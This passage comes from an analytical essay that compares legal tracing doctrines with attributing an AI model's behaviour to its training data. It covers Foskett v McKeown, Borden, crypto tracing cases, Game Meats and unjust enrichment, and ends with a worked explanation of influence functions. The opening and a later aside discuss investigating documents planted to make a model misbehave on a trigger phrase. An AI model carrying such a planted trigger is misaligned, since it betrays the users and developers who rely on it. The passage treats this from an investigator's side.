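The order of events matters much more in a model. A bank can let a payment go out before the money to cover it comes in, but a model can't learn from a document before training reaches it. If a copy of the model saved before it trained on the planted documents already misbehaves on the trigger phrase, those documents did not start the misbehaviour, whatever their author planned. Farnhill also cited a 2014 Court of Appeal decision, *Relfo v Varsani*, in which the court said that a person's intention can support an inference that one payment replaced another but is not enough by itself. The same seems right for someone who plants documents to corrupt a model. Their plan is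 good evidence of what they were trying to do, but an investigator still has to check whether it worked.

If a court extended Farnhill's requirements to models, they would not rule out data attribution. An attribution expert might be better placed than Moore to meet them, because Moore could not check his chain against what the fraudsters had actually done. A developer with enough computing power can retrain a model without certain documents and see whether the attribution scores predicted the change.

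### Tokens that can be told apart

D'Aloia might have avoided choosing between tracing rules if he could have followed his own tokens. Moore said in cross-examination that he could not pick out D'Aloia's USDT from a mixed balance, and that only Tether could. Tether's published description of the system supported him. Bitkub argued that each transfer destroys the old token and creates a new one, which would leave nothing to follow.

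Farnhill decided, on evidence he admitted was limited, that a USDT token persists when it changes hands and keeps its identity when mixed with others. The rules for mixed funds are needed only when nobody can tell which part belongs to whom. In principle, a claimant can follow USDT through a wallet that also holds other people's tokens. D'Aloia failed because nobody had produced Tether's records or any other evidence that would have made this possible.

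Mr Justice Bright took a different approach in *Smithers v Persons Unknown* (2026), after two women lost about £10.5 million in a cryptocurrency fraud. According to Cadbury's *Served on the blockchain*, he accepted expert evidence that bitcoin does not merge into a single balance. Each payment creates a separate unit, called an unspent transaction output, which remains identifiable until someone spends it. The bitcoin at the receiving addresses was therefore the same property that the fraudsters had taken, and the judge ordered its return. For Ethereum and USD Coin, another token tied to the dollar, he accepted that units lose their identity on transfer, and he awarded compensation instead. Pease, Eggleton and colleagues (2026) report the same remedies in *BTC's on-chain fingerprint*.

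It is odd that one dollar token keeps its identity while another loses it, but differences in the evidence may explain this. Farnhill had Tether's description of its records, whereas none of the defendants against whom Bright gave judgment had offered any answer to the claim. Bitcoin has separate units, but a claimant still needs a tracing rule once one transaction spends several people's outputs together. The blockchain shows that transaction's inputs and outputs, but not which input became which output.

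This reasoning is less helpful to a contributor to a training set. Tether's records would be useful to a claimant because a token that enters a wallet is still a token when it leaves. Training does not preserve a novel as a unit, so even a developer's complete records would prove only that the novel was in the set.

### Last in, first out

Courts require less of a claimant who only wants to stop money from disappearing before a trial. RPC's *Cryptocurrency* reports that at an earlier hearing in *Smithers*, in January 2026, the judge had to consider whether last in, first out worked as well for bitcoin as tracing by unspent outputs. The investigators' method risked freezing innocent people's property. Tonnard (2026), in *Jurisdictional Gateways and Freezing Orders*, reports that the court kept the freezing order in place anyway. He sees this as a pragmatic decision in favour of victims, and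 warns that quick but inaccurate tracing may lead a court to narrow an order later.

On the ledger at the start of this section, last in, first out would treat the stolen £100 as B's, so A and C would get £100 each. If a court applied that rule to everybody, it would be no more arbitrary than *Clayton's Case*. But if each investor's expert can pick a rule after seeing the accounts, the claims can add up to more than the fund. A's expert would choose last in, first out and B's would choose first in, first out, so each would claim £100. C gets £100 under either rule, so the three would claim £300 from a fund of £200.

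Last in, first out also suits a victim whose coins pass quickly through a chain of wallets, because it treats the next payment out of each wallet as theirs and leaves behind any coins that were there before. Investigators used it in *Wilden v Person Unknown* (Vassall-Adams, 2026) for a German businessman who had lost his life savings, about 32.46 bitcoin. They said they had traced every coin to the exchange HTX, even though the thieves had pooled the money with funds from other sources. HTX had received 33.04 bitcoin, and the investigators calculated the businessman's "share of loss" so that it equalled exactly what he had transferred.

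Vassall-Adams accepted from the investigators' report that the bitcoin had kept its identity despite the mixing, and continued the freezing order until trial. Freshfields' *Tracing cryptoassets in the English High Court* (2026) attributes this to the precision of the evidence, which listed the address, amount and date of each transfer to the exchange. But Moore also gave exact figures for every transfer, and such precision does not explain why last in, first out is the right way to divide a pool. If the investigators could have followed the same coins throughout, they would hardly have needed a rule for which coins left first. The judge had to decide only whether there was a good arguable case, and neither defendant appeared. Reed Smith's *English High Court grants freezing and disclosure orders* adds that the decision does not seem to deal with what happens once an exchange moves a customer's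 coins into its general pool.

The judge also held that the businessman was entitled to information from the exchange's owner about who controlled the account. A court can order this only if there are good grounds for thinking that the assets belonged to the claimant. A novelist doesn't own the information in a developer's copy of her book, so she would probably have to get the training records by another route, such as disclosure in a copyright claim.

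An earlier case, *Jones v Persons Unknown*, shows the danger of accepting uncontested tracing evidence. The claimant had obtained an order for the exchange Huobi to hand over about 89 bitcoin. Another exchange, Kyrrex, then said that the address in question had never received the claimant's bitcoin and held Kyrrex's own assets. Kingsley Napley report that in 2025 the court found that the expert evidence had probably misled the original judge, but refused to set the order aside because the claimant's side had misled him innocently. CMS's *Jones v Persons Unknown* draws attention to the harm that such evidence can do to third parties. Kyrrex at least knew that someone had claimed its bitcoin, but if a court accepted one author's evidence that a model's prose came from her books, other authors whose work might explain it equally well would probably never hear about the case.

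## Tracing without causation: Foskett v McKeown

In the pooled-money cases, the victims were dividing a loss. *Foskett v McKeown* (2000) instead concerned a gain of nearly £1 million, which would have been the same without the victims' money.

In November 1986 Timothy Murphy took out a £1 million life insurance policy with a premium of £10,220 a year. He and an associate later sold plots of building land in the Algarve. About 220 buyers paid £2,645,000, which the associate was supposed to hold on trust until they got their plots. Nobody developed the land, and the money was gone by the time the buyers were due a refund. The House of Lords recorded that £20,440 of the buyers' money had paid Murphy's fourth and fifth premiums, in 1989 and 1990. He had paid the first two himself. The source of the third was in dispute, although according to the Court of Appeal the first judge had traced £596.74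 of the buyers' money into it.

Murphy killed himself in March 1991, and in June the insurers paid out £1,000,580.04 on a policy that had cost £51,100. He had left nine tenths of the benefit to his three children, who knew nothing of the theft. The buyers claimed at least 40% of the payout because Murphy had used their money to pay two of the five premiums. The children replied that the buyers should get nothing, or at most the £20,440 spent on those two premiums, with interest.

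The children's case relied on how the policy worked. Each premium after the first earned Murphy notional units in an investment fund, and every year the insurers cancelled enough units to cover the cost of his life insurance. If he had stopped paying premiums, the cover would have continued until no units were left. The units from the earlier premiums would have lasted until after his death, so the insurers would have paid the same amount without the two premiums he paid with stolen money.

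### A share or a charge

The buyers wanted a share because a charge would only have secured the sum taken from them. If a claimant's money makes up c of the total T that paid for an asset, and the asset is now worth V, the two remedies are worth

share = (c/T) × V

charge = c, or V if the asset is worth less than c

The buyers' £20,440 was 40% of the £51,100 in premiums. Leaving interest aside, the remedies compare like this:

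| Value of the policy | 40% share | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000,580 | £400,232 | £20,440 |
| £51,100 | £20,440 | £20,440 |
| £30,000 | £12,000 | £20,440 |
| £15,000 | £6,000 | £15,000 |

A share is better for the claimant than a charge whenever the asset is worth more than the contributors paid for it in total. A share also makes small factual disputes matter more. Proving the extra £596.74 in the third premium would add £596.74 to the charge, but about £11,685 to the share.

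Lord Millett held that a claimant may choose between the two against a wrongdoer, and against anyone who received the asset from the wrongdoer without paying for it. Murphy's children were in the latter group.

### Why the buyers got their share

The Court of Appeal had given the buyers only their money back with interest. The House of Lords reversed that decision by three to two. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who was in the majority, had sided with the children at the end of the hearing but changed his mind when he read Lord Millett's draft speech.

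The majority began with the buyers' equitable ownership of the stolen money under the trust. Murphy paid that money to the insurers as premiums. In return for all the premiums, including those he paid with his own money, he had a single right against the insurers, much as a customer who makes several deposits has a single bank balance. When he died, that right became the payout. Because the buyers' money had paid for two fifths of the policy, they owned two fifths of the payout. Lord Browne-Wilkinson called this "a case of hard-nosed property rights", meaning that the judges had no discretion to give the buyers less on grounds of fairness.

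Lord Millett answered the objection that the last two premiums had added nothing by saying that the question was "one of attribution not causation". He thought a causal test would make ownership depend arbitrarily on the order of payments. Had Murphy used stolen money for the first two premiums and his own for the last three, the same test would have favoured the buyers and left the children with nothing. Under that test, nobody would have known who owned the policy until Murphy died. Lord Browne-Wilkinson thought the payments fixed the parties' rights at a time when nobody knew what would happen. Nair (2015), in *Justifying Claims Based on Unauthorised Substitution*, points out that missing the later premiums would have made the policy more likely to lapse before Murphy's death. The stolen money did buy some protection, even though he turned out not to need it.

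The dissenting judges, Lords Steyn and Hope, compared Murphy to a trustee who spends trust money on improving his own house. The beneficiaries can have a charge for the money, but they get a share of the house only if the work made it more valuable. Lord Hope thought that the court could consider why the insurers had paid, now that they had, and that the stolen premiums were not the reason. Lord Steyn added that if the children had known, they would have insisted that their father not use the money.

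The dissenters fairly conclude that the children gained nothing from the theft. Their account is less convincing on who owned the policy, because somebody had to own it in 1990, when no one could have applied their test. The children had not paid for it either. *Hard-Nosed Property Rights or Unjust Enrichment?* (Tang Hang Wu, 2001) quotes an old American judgment that warned against showing wrongdoers a sure way to provide for their families.

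Lord Millett also rejected the complaint that the buyers would get a windfall. If A buys a winning lottery ticket with B's money, it doesn't matter that A could have used his own money. If B had found out before the draw, he could have chosen between taking the ticket and demanding his money back, and A can't take that choice away by hiding the theft.

### Causation without an exchange

Proving causation is not enough for tracing, even though a court can trace without causation. Cutts (2016), in *Tracing, Value and Transactions*, discusses *Yugraneft v Abramovich* (2008), in which a company alleged a fraud that had reduced the value of its stake in an oil venture and raised the value of shares in another company, Sibneft. The claimant tried to trace into the money from the sale of Sibneft. The judge refused because the connection was at best causal and the claimant still had its stake, which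 nobody had exchanged for the Sibneft shares.

Nair takes a simpler example from another scholar, Oesterle. A thief has $100 of his own in gold coins. He steals bonds worth $100, swaps them for food and eats it. He might have spent the coins if he had not stolen the bonds, so the theft may well be why he still has the coins. But the owner of the bonds can't trace into the coins, because the thief exchanged the bonds for food.

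### Value or transactions

Lord Millett described tracing as a search for value that passes from one asset into the next, and the Privy Council later took the same view in *Brazil v Durant*. Cutts argues that nothing passes between the assets. If "value" means market price, it changes in almost every bargain. A trustee may spend £10 of trust money on a bottle of wine worth £100, or one worth 10p, and the beneficiary can trace into either. If "value" means a person's overall wealth, it is hard to see why courts insist on an exchange, as in *Yugraneft*. And if it means only the owner's ability to exchange an asset for something else, that ability is a feature of the old asset and can't move into the new one.

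Cutts concludes that claimants really trace through transactions, which a court identifies from what the parties intended and did. On this view, a payment that passes through several banks can be a single transaction. If someone buys a car on credit, planning to repay the loan with stolen money, and then does so, the car can count as bought with that money.

Whayman (2018), in *Obligation and Property in Tracing Claims*, agrees with Cutts about value but thinks the parties' intentions can't explain *Foskett* either. Murphy meant to use the stolen money to pay for his policy, but the money went towards the investment units and wasn't needed for the life cover that produced the payout. Whayman argues that because a trustee must not profit from his position, the court treats what he buys with trust money as bought for the beneficiaries.

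That would explain why the buyers could share in the gain, but not why they got only 40% of it. Whayman concedes that an unlimited duty of loyalty would have given them everything, and he borrows the rule of proportionate shares from property law to reach the actual result. Cutts's theory fits the case more easily if the life cover and the investment units were parts of one contract and the premiums were its price, which is how the majority understood the policy.

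### Is a novel exchanged for a model?

A novelist whose books made no measurable difference to a model is in a similar position to the buyers in *Foskett*, as is someone whose text appears in the training set so many times that no single copy makes a difference. The case therefore looks promising for the novelist, but Murphy exchanged money for the insurers' promise, whereas a developer who trains a model on a novel still has the file.

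Cutts defines a legal transaction as an act that changes the rights of two or more people because someone intended it to. A car crash is not a transaction even if the driver crashes on purpose, although the driver will owe compensation. Training is similar. It changes the model's weights and may make the developer liable for copyright infringement, but the developer does not acquire the model by giving up any of the novelist's rights.

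Even supporters of the value theory require an exchange, although the theory seems to suit the novelist's claim better because people readily say that a model has absorbed the value of the books it learned from. If she proved by retraining that her books made the model more valuable, she would have the kind of causal connection that failed in *Yugraneft*. Whayman's theory requires a duty of loyalty, which a stranger who copies her books doesn't owe her. Nair's own theory requires the defendant to have had the power to deprive the claimant of a right and to have used it to acquire something else, but the developer has no power to dispose of the novelist's copyright.

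*Foskett* would help her if there were a real exchange. If a trustee stole money from her trust and bought a model with it, she could trace the money into the model, even if the trustee could have afforded the model without her money.

Fine-tuning raises a further difficulty because the developer uses the new data to improve a model it already has. In *Re Diplock* (1948), a hospital had spent £1,137 that it received by mistake on improving its buildings. The Court of Appeal would not treat this as a mixed purchase, though it might have treated money paid into a bank account that way. In *Foskett*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson defended the distinction by arguing that a mixed fund can be divided, whereas improved land cannot be separated into the land and the money spent on it. A fine-tuned model is more like the hospital. If a court followed the dissenters' approach to improvements, a contributor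 would get a share only by proving that the data had made the model more valuable, and Murphy's victims did not need that kind of evidence of causation.

Like any proportionate sharing, the majority's approach spreads responsibility over the whole training set, which is a defect when investigating planted documents. Lord Millett's reasons for avoiding causation also don't apply here, because the owner of a policy needs to know her rights before the insured dies, whereas an investigator starts after the model has misbehaved. The investigator wants to know what caused the misbehaviour, much as Lord Hope wanted to know what caused the payout.

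### Counting a contribution in words

If a court did give the novelist a share, it would have to decide how to measure it, and even the majority in *Foskett* disagreed about that. Lords Hoffmann and Browne-Wilkinson divided the payout in proportion to the premiums each side's money had paid. Lord Millett wanted to divide the investment part according to the units each premium had earned, because the insurers had allocated more units for later premiums than for earlier ones. He compared this to paying pounds into a dollar account, where the contributors' shares would depend on how many dollars each payment bought. Lord Hoffmann thought the insurers' formula would be irrelevant even if it referred to "the movements of the heavenly bodies".

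Everyone in that case had contributed money. Suppose instead that a developer spends £100 million on a model worth £10 billion and trains it on ten trillion words, of which the novelist's twelve books supply 1.2 million. If a court measured her share by word count, it would be worth £1,200. If it compared the £120 price of the books with the developer's total spending, her share would be worth £12,000. If it used the £1,000 a book she would have charged for permission, her share would be worth £1.2 million. But if every other contributor charged the same rate per word, the total cost would rise to about £100 billion, and her share would fall back to about £1,200.

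None of these figures depends on whether her books improved the model. Counting words also leaves out the developer's engineers and computers, while counting costs requires pricing material that most contributors never offered for sale.

A charge would be easier to calculate, because the court would have to price only what the developer took, not the model or anyone else's contribution. The novelist would still have to trace her books into the model to get a charge. It would also be worth little more to her than an ordinary award of the same sum unless the developer became insolvent.

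## Materials used up in making something new: Borden v Scottish Timber and Game Meats

The stolen money in *Foskett* went into a policy that the judges could divide by counting premiums. Training is closer to manufacturing, because it turns text into something else. The English Court of Appeal dealt with a change of that kind in *Borden (U.K.) Ltd v Scottish Timber Products Ltd* (1979).

Borden supplied resin that Scottish Timber used to glue wood chips into chipboard. Scottish Timber could store only two days' supply, so Borden knew its customer would use each delivery almost at once, before paying for it. Borden said that under its terms of sale it owned the resin until Scottish Timber had paid in full. Workers mixed the resin with hardeners and an emulsion to make the glue, and after that nobody could recover the resin. When a receiver took over Scottish Timber's business in September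 1977, Borden claimed it was owed £318,321.27.

Borden first claimed to own part of the chipboard, but lost on that point at trial and did not appeal. It also claimed a charge on the chipboard, and on the money from selling it, to the extent that they represented the resin. Judge Rubin allowed this second claim. He thought Scottish Timber was a bailee, somebody who holds goods that belong to someone else, and therefore owed Borden a fiduciary duty. He saw no reason why tracing should end when the resin was made into chipboard, though he capped the claim at the contract price.

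The Court of Appeal reversed his decision. A bailee normally has to give the goods back, but Scottish Timber was free to use up the resin. Lord Justice Bridge therefore described the contract in *Borden (UK) Ltd v Scottish Timber Products Ltd* as "essentially one of sale and purchase". Borden's title to the resin ended when Scottish Timber made it into chipboard, because it no longer existed as resin. The chipboard belonged to Scottish Timber from the start.

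Bridge asked what would happen if a merchant sold cattle cake to a farmer, or fuel to a steelmaker, on similar terms. Borden's barrister conceded that the merchant could not trace into the cattle or the steel, because the farmer and the steelmaker would have consumed the goods. Bridge could not see where to draw the line between consuming goods and using them in manufacture.

He also saw a problem in deciding how much of the product's value to credit to one ingredient. Suppose a board sells for £150 and takes £50 of wood chips, £20 of resin and £30 of labour and machine time. The resin is a fifth of the cost, which would credit it with £30 of the price. But without resin the factory has only £50 of chips, so the resin also seems to account for £100. The chip supplier could argue the same way and claim £130, and the two claims would total £230 for a £150 board.

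Borden could show without an expert that the resin was in the chipboard and that there would have been no chipboard without it, but it still got no share. This counts against the novelist, whose evidence of presence and causation would be much weaker.

Loss of title matters less to someone investigating planted documents. If the boards had given off poisonous fumes, Borden's loss of title would not have affected whether its resin was to blame. The investigation would have been difficult because Scottish Timber also bought resin from other suppliers. But Scottish Timber had only two days' storage, so the delivery dates might have shown whose resin went into the bad boards. A developer's training log is less helpful than those dates, because each training step depends on the ones before it.

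A supplier can protect itself better by contract. Bridge said that a seller who wants rights over the finished product must expressly stipulate for them. For example, in the High Court of Australia's *Associated Alloys Pty Limited v ACN 001 452 106 Pty Limited* (2000), a steel supplier's terms required the buyer to hold part of the proceeds of products made with the steel on trust for the supplier. Building Law Monthly's *Title Retention, Mixed Materials, Charges and Trusts* calls the decision a landmark because the court accepted that such a trust could work, even though it covered only as much of the money as the buyer owed. The supplier still lost because it had not proved that the payments the buyer received were linked to the steel on its unpaid invoices.

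A newspaper that licenses its archive to a developer could try a similar clause, covering part of the income from any model trained on the archive. The clause would need to define that income without requiring anyone to trace an answer back to an article. A novelist whose books the developer copied without a licence couldn't use such a clause, because there is no contract between them.

### Oil, grain and engines

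*Borden* would have been decided differently if Scottish Timber had poured the resin into a tank with another supplier's resin of the same kind. Lawyers call such a mixture confusion, after the Roman *confusio*. vLex's *Title Troubles*, an article on blended petroleum, explains that Roman lawyers used *confusio* for liquids such as wine, which the owners then shared. They used *commixtio* for solids such as grain, which they thought the owners could in principle separate and take back.

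Mr Justice Staughton treated crude oil as a case of confusion in *Indian Oil Corporation v Greenstone Shipping SA* (1988). Shipowners had mixed their own oil with a cargo on its way to India. The receivers of the cargo relied on the old rule in *Lupton v White*, under which the innocent party takes the whole mixture. Staughton held that the parties owned the mixture in common, and that the receivers could take out as much oil as had been theirs. If 90,000 barrels were theirs and 10,000 the shipowners', they would get 90,000 barrels instead of 100,000. Any doubt about the quantity would go against the shipowners, since they had mixed the oil.

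The same approach applies to solids that nobody can tell apart in practice. In a nineteenth-century shipping case, bales of cotton belonging to several owners lost their identifying marks, and one firm could recognise only two of its 43 bales. The court made the owners co-owners of the unidentified cotton in proportion to each one's contribution.

These rules work because mixing doesn't change what kind of thing the contents are. An owner who put in 90,000 barrels can take out 90,000 barrels of something very similar, and doesn't care which ones they are. Someone who contributed twelve novels to a training set can't take an equivalent quantity of anything out of the model.

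Before training, however, the novelist can still identify her work fairly easily in the training set on the developer's discs. An article on another oil case, *Retaining Proprietary Rights at Common Law Through Mixtures and Changes*, contrasts oil with a thief's collection of paintings, from which each owner can pick out their own. A training set is like the paintings if the developer has kept the files and their labels. If the developer has removed titles and names, it is more like the cotton, but somebody with a copy of the book can still search for its sentences. Unlike the owner of a painting, however, the novelist doesn't own the developer's copy.

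Accession applies when someone attaches one thing to another, such as a new handle to a knife. The owner of the main thing usually gets the whole. But a supplier may keep its title to a part that is unchanged and comes off easily, as lawprof.co's *Borden (UK) Ltd v Scottish Timber Products Ltd [1981] Ch 25* explains. The standard example is an engine bolted into a generator.

Some AI systems have parts like that engine. A developer may keep a publisher's articles in a separate database, which the software searches when a user asks a question, and can delete them without changing the model. Fine-tuning on the same articles is more like painting a car. The paint can't be recovered in a usable form, and the car is the main thing, so the car's owner keeps it. By that test, the owner of the existing model would win almost every dispute over fine-tuning data. But the test doesn't determine who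 should own the existing model, which is itself the product of other people's data.

### The maker of a new thing

Specification, the doctrine that training most resembles, applies when someone makes a new thing out of another person's materials. Roman jurists disagreed over whether the maker or the owner of the materials should own the product. The emperor Justinian adopted a compromise under which it belonged to the owner of the materials if it could be turned back into them, and otherwise to the maker. A silver cup therefore belonged to the owner of the silver, because it could be melted down, while wine made from someone else's grapes belonged to the person who made it.

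English judges had less reason to develop such rules. *Admixture of Goods in English Law* points out that the Romans had to decide who owned a mixture or a new product because their action for recovering goods depended on ownership. Justinian's rule would have given the same result as *Borden*, because nobody could turn chipboard back into resin. Under the same rule, the developer would own a model, because nobody can turn it back into its training set, apart from passages it has memorised.

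American courts added a test of the maker's honesty. In *Wetherbee v. Green* (1871), a man cut timber worth about $25 and made it into barrel hoops worth about $700. The Supreme Court of Michigan held that he could keep the hoops if he had honestly believed he had permission, though he would have to pay for the timber. In *Silsbury v. McCoon* (1850), New York's highest court held that whiskey made from corn belonged to the corn's owner if the maker knew he had no right to the corn. Lawyers call such a maker a wrongful improver.

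In 2022 Elder proposed using this rule for AI models. A developer that reasonably thought it had a licence would keep its model and pay for the data, while one that knowingly took books from a pirate site would risk losing the model. The proposal's advantage over Justinian's compromise is that it takes account of fault. It would also discourage developers from copying first and negotiating later.

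It fits models badly in other respects. The whiskey came from one owner's corn, so the court knew whom to give it to. If a developer wrongfully used books by 100,000 authors, a court could not give the whole model to each of them. It would have to make them co-owners, which requires deciding each author's share, or give everything to whoever sued first. The model would also be worth far more relative to the material taken. The hoops were worth 28 times as much as the timber, whereas the £10 billion model in the earlier example is worth more than 80 million times the £120 price of the novelist's books.

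The wrongful-improver rule also provides no evidence about the model's behaviour. A court applying it would ask what the developer knew and whether the new product came from the claimant's materials, but not how much those materials contributed.

### Hidden cameras in an abattoir

In November 2026 the High Court of Australia decided a case in which someone had made a new asset by committing a wrong, but had not used up any of the victim's materials. That case is closer to the novelist's position than the cases about corn or resin are.

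Game Meats slaughters goats at a fenced site in Eurobin, Victoria. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *The Game Meats Company of Australia Pty Ltd v Farm Transparency International* (2025), people acting for Farm Transparency, an animal protection group, crawled under the fence at night seven times between January and April 2024 to install hidden cameras and later collect them. The group made a film of about 14 minutes, sent it to the responsible government department and a television network, and then put it on its own website. Game Meats sued the same day.

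The trial judge awarded Game Meats A$130,000 for trespass, including A$100,000 to punish the group. He refused to ban publication or give the company the copyright. Wolters Kluwer's *Should constructive trusts apply to copyright* explains that the company took its copyright argument from a 2001 case about another abattoir. In that case, two High Court judges suggested that a person who makes a film by invading someone's rights might hold the copyright on a constructive trust, a trust that a court imposes whether or not anyone intended one.

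Three appeal judges accepted the argument in August 2025. Justice Jackman, who wrote the main judgment, acknowledged that the parties already had some relationship in the cases behind the 2001 suggestion. In one, a draftsman had patented a crane brake that he designed on his employer's instructions. Game Meats had no such relationship with Farm Transparency, so Jackman also looked to cases in which courts treat a thief as holding stolen property on trust for the victim. The comparison is imperfect because a theft victim owned the property before the theft, whereas this copyright didn't exist until the trespassers made the film. The court nevertheless ordered Farm Transparency to transfer the copyright, delete the footage and stop publishing it, except to the department.

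The High Court set aside the copyright order. The Hawkesbury Gazette's *The public’s ability to hold power to account starts with being able* (2026) reports that Farm Transparency still may not publish the footage and must destroy its copies. The judges were concerned about people who had not trespassed. Hicks and Bromberg (2026) report in *Australia* that Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Gleeson noted that Game Meats kept describing control of the footage as "the prize". With the copyright, the company could have sued the department, the television network or anyone else who had the film, and the two judges thought this would affect freedom of expression. The other judges agreed with two campaign groups that the trust could seriously interfere with third parties' freedoms and interests.

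The High Court of Australia's *Farm Transparency International Limited v The Game Meats Company of Australia* lists among the issues whether a more limited remedy would best serve justice and whether a court can use an injunction to reverse the consequences of a completed trespass. The outcome suggests that both answers were yes. The decision therefore seems to leave room for a trust over a wrongfully made asset in another case where an order against the wrongdoer alone would not be enough.

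The decision does not bind English courts, but it fits Newey's comparison in *Harris* between a copyright infringer and a trespassing trader. It is also discouraging for the novelist, because Game Meats had a much simpler case on the facts. The film showed only its premises and would not have existed without the trespass. If that did not give Game Meats ownership of the film, a contributor of one ten-millionth of a training set can hardly expect to own part of the model. A right over a model would also affect more outsiders, including the developer's customers and every other contributor.

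The comparison is weaker on free speech. The judges were protecting people who might want to show the public what happens in an abattoir, and their interest is more pressing than that of a company that has bought a copy of a model to run its help desk. The order to destroy the footage is also harder to apply to a model. Deleting the film harmed only Farm Transparency, while deleting a model, as American regulators have ordered in some cases, also destroys what the developer made from everyone else's data.

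### Paying for the benefit

A contributor could avoid the argument over ownership by claiming in unjust enrichment. An English court deciding such a claim asks whether the defendant gained a benefit, whether the gain was at the claimant's expense, whether it was unjust, and whether the defendant has a defence. The usual remedy is a sum of money equal to the value of the benefit. (Planted documents make a model worse, so their author could not complain that the developer had gained from them.)

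Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan (2025), in *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, propose this as a middle course. They think American copyright law offers only extremes. If training infringes copyright, injunctions and enormous statutory damages could end the industry. If it is fair use, authors get nothing and may stop writing, which would eventually leave developers with little new human work to train on. Under their proposal, authors could not stop the training, but developers would have to pay roughly the market value of what they received, because the authors never meant it as a gift. A court would set the price by imagining the bargain the two sides could have made.

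They overstate how stark the choice is, since authors and developers can settle a copyright claim for money, as the parties did in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Their argument about causation is more relevant here. They say unjust enrichment removes the need to identify the training data, which would be a great advantage over tracing. A market price does remove part of the problem, because a court can value a licence to use twelve novels without knowing which of the model's sentences the novels influenced, much as a landlord can charge rent without proving what the tenant earned in the building.

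A landlord has to show that the tenant was there. Similarly, an author must at least prove that her books were in the training set, because otherwise she has conferred no benefit on the developer. D'Aloia's claim in unjust enrichment failed for lack of similar proof. A court could avoid this requirement by making developers pay into a common fund for all authors, but that would be closer to a levy than to a claim that a particular developer gained at a particular author's expense.

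Li and Lee (2026), in *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI’s unauthorised use of protected data*, extend the idea to personal data and to people's voices and faces. They want courts to focus on what the developer gained instead of whether it did anything wrong, partly because judges may hesitate to call training wrongful if that would hold back the technology. This would make a case easier only for a contributor who can prove that the developer used her data.

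American claimants face a further obstacle, because courts often hold that federal copyright law displaces, or pre-empts, an unjust enrichment claim over the same copying. Li and Lee give *Kadrey v. Meta* as an example. The claimant in *Millette v. OpenAI* tried suing for unjust enrichment alone. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan hope to avoid pre-emption by basing the claim on the training rather than the earlier collection of data. A court seems unlikely to accept this easily, since a developer can't train a model on a book without copying it.

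Li and Lee say that English law allows a claim in unjust enrichment alongside one for copyright infringement, but they cite a 1999 law journal article for this, not a judgment. The novelist would also struggle to show that the gain was at her expense. In *Investment Trust Companies v HMRC* (2017), the UK Supreme Court explained that the purpose of the law of unjust enrichment is to correct defective transfers of value, which normally means that the claimant has lost something by providing the benefit. The novelist still has her novel after it is copied. Her best answer is that she lost the fee she could have charged, but English courts can already award a reasonable licence fee as damages for copyright infringement.

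Even with liability settled, the price reached in the imaginary bargain can vary widely depending on who negotiates. If the developer negotiated with the novelist alone, it could refuse to pay more than a few pounds, because a model trained without her twelve books would be almost exactly as good. If it had to negotiate with all novelists together, it might pay a great deal to avoid training a model without any fiction. Her share of that payment could be many times what she would get alone, even though her books and their effect on the model are the same. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan's remedy therefore requires a court to decide who would have taken part in the negotiation, which it cannot determine by measuring the model.

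## Influence functions on a 52-billion-parameter language model

Retraining a model for each contributor takes too much computation, so researchers often use influence functions. These estimate from the trained model how its behaviour would differ if one training example had been left out, a difference called the example's leave-one-out effect. Statisticians devised influence functions to measure how much a result depends on one observation, and Koh and Liang (2017) applied them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

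### Taking one number out of an average

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and four training examples, the numbers 2, 4, 4 and 10. With squared-error loss, the best w is their mean, 5. Without the 10 the best w is 3.33, so the leave-one-out effect of the 10 is 1.67.

An influence function estimates this without refitting the model. Each number has a weight of 1/4 in the average loss. If the 10 instead has a weight of 1/4 plus some small amount ε, deleting it means setting ε to −1/4. At w = 5, the gradient of the loss on the 10 is 2 × (5 − 10) = −10, so giving the 10 more weight raises w. The rise is smaller when the average loss has greater curvature, which is how fast its gradient changes as w moves. Here the curvature is 2, so w rises at a rate of 10 / 2 = 5 for each unit of ε. Deleting the 10 should therefore lower w by 5 × 1/4 = 1.25, to 3.75.

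The true fall is 1.67. The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the loss with the 10 still included. Deleting the 10 removes its pull and also a quarter of the curvature, which drops from 2 to 1.5. A quarter of the pull is 2.5, which gives 1.25 when divided by 2 and 1.67 when divided by 1.5. Koh and Liang's derivation leaves out this correction because it hardly matters when ε is tiny.

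For an average of n numbers, the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true effect, so it is 25% too low with four numbers and 0.1% too low with a thousand. The error grows again when the individual estimates are added up to predict the effect of removing a large group. If the group is a tenth of the numbers, the total is 10% too low. This error is negligible for twelve novels among ten trillion words, but estimates for a large model have worse errors from other sources.

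### The formula for many weights

The same steps work for a model with many weights. At the best weights, θ̂, the gradient of the average loss is zero. Give example z an extra ε of importance, and the best weights shift by some amount Δ to a point where the new gradient is zero:

HΔ + ε∇ℓ(z; θ̂) ≈ 0

Here ∇ stands for the gradient, and H, the Hessian, is a table of curvatures with an entry for every pair of weights. Solving for the shift gives

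Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ̂)

The inverse, H⁻¹, does the job that dividing by 2 did in the example. To carry the shift through to a behaviour f, multiply it by the gradient of f, which records how sensitive the behaviour is to each weight. Removing z means ε = −1/n, so the effect of z is

f(θ̂) − f(θ̂₋z) ≈ −(1/n) × ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂)

For the 10, this is −(1/4) × 1 × (1/2) × (−10) = 1.25, as before.

Like the effects of Anna's and Ben's numbers, these estimates don't work as shares. The estimates for the four numbers are −0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and 1.25, which add up to zero. The estimates always add up to zero at the best weights, whatever behaviour f measures, because the gradients of all the losses add up to zero there.

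Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that the loss has one lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is true of a large language model, because many sets of weights are equally good and developers stop training before the weights converge to any of them.

### Making the calculation affordable

Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto calculated influence scores for four language models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reports that the previous record was 300 million parameters. A full Hessian for the largest model would have about 2.7 billion trillion entries, so the researchers used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

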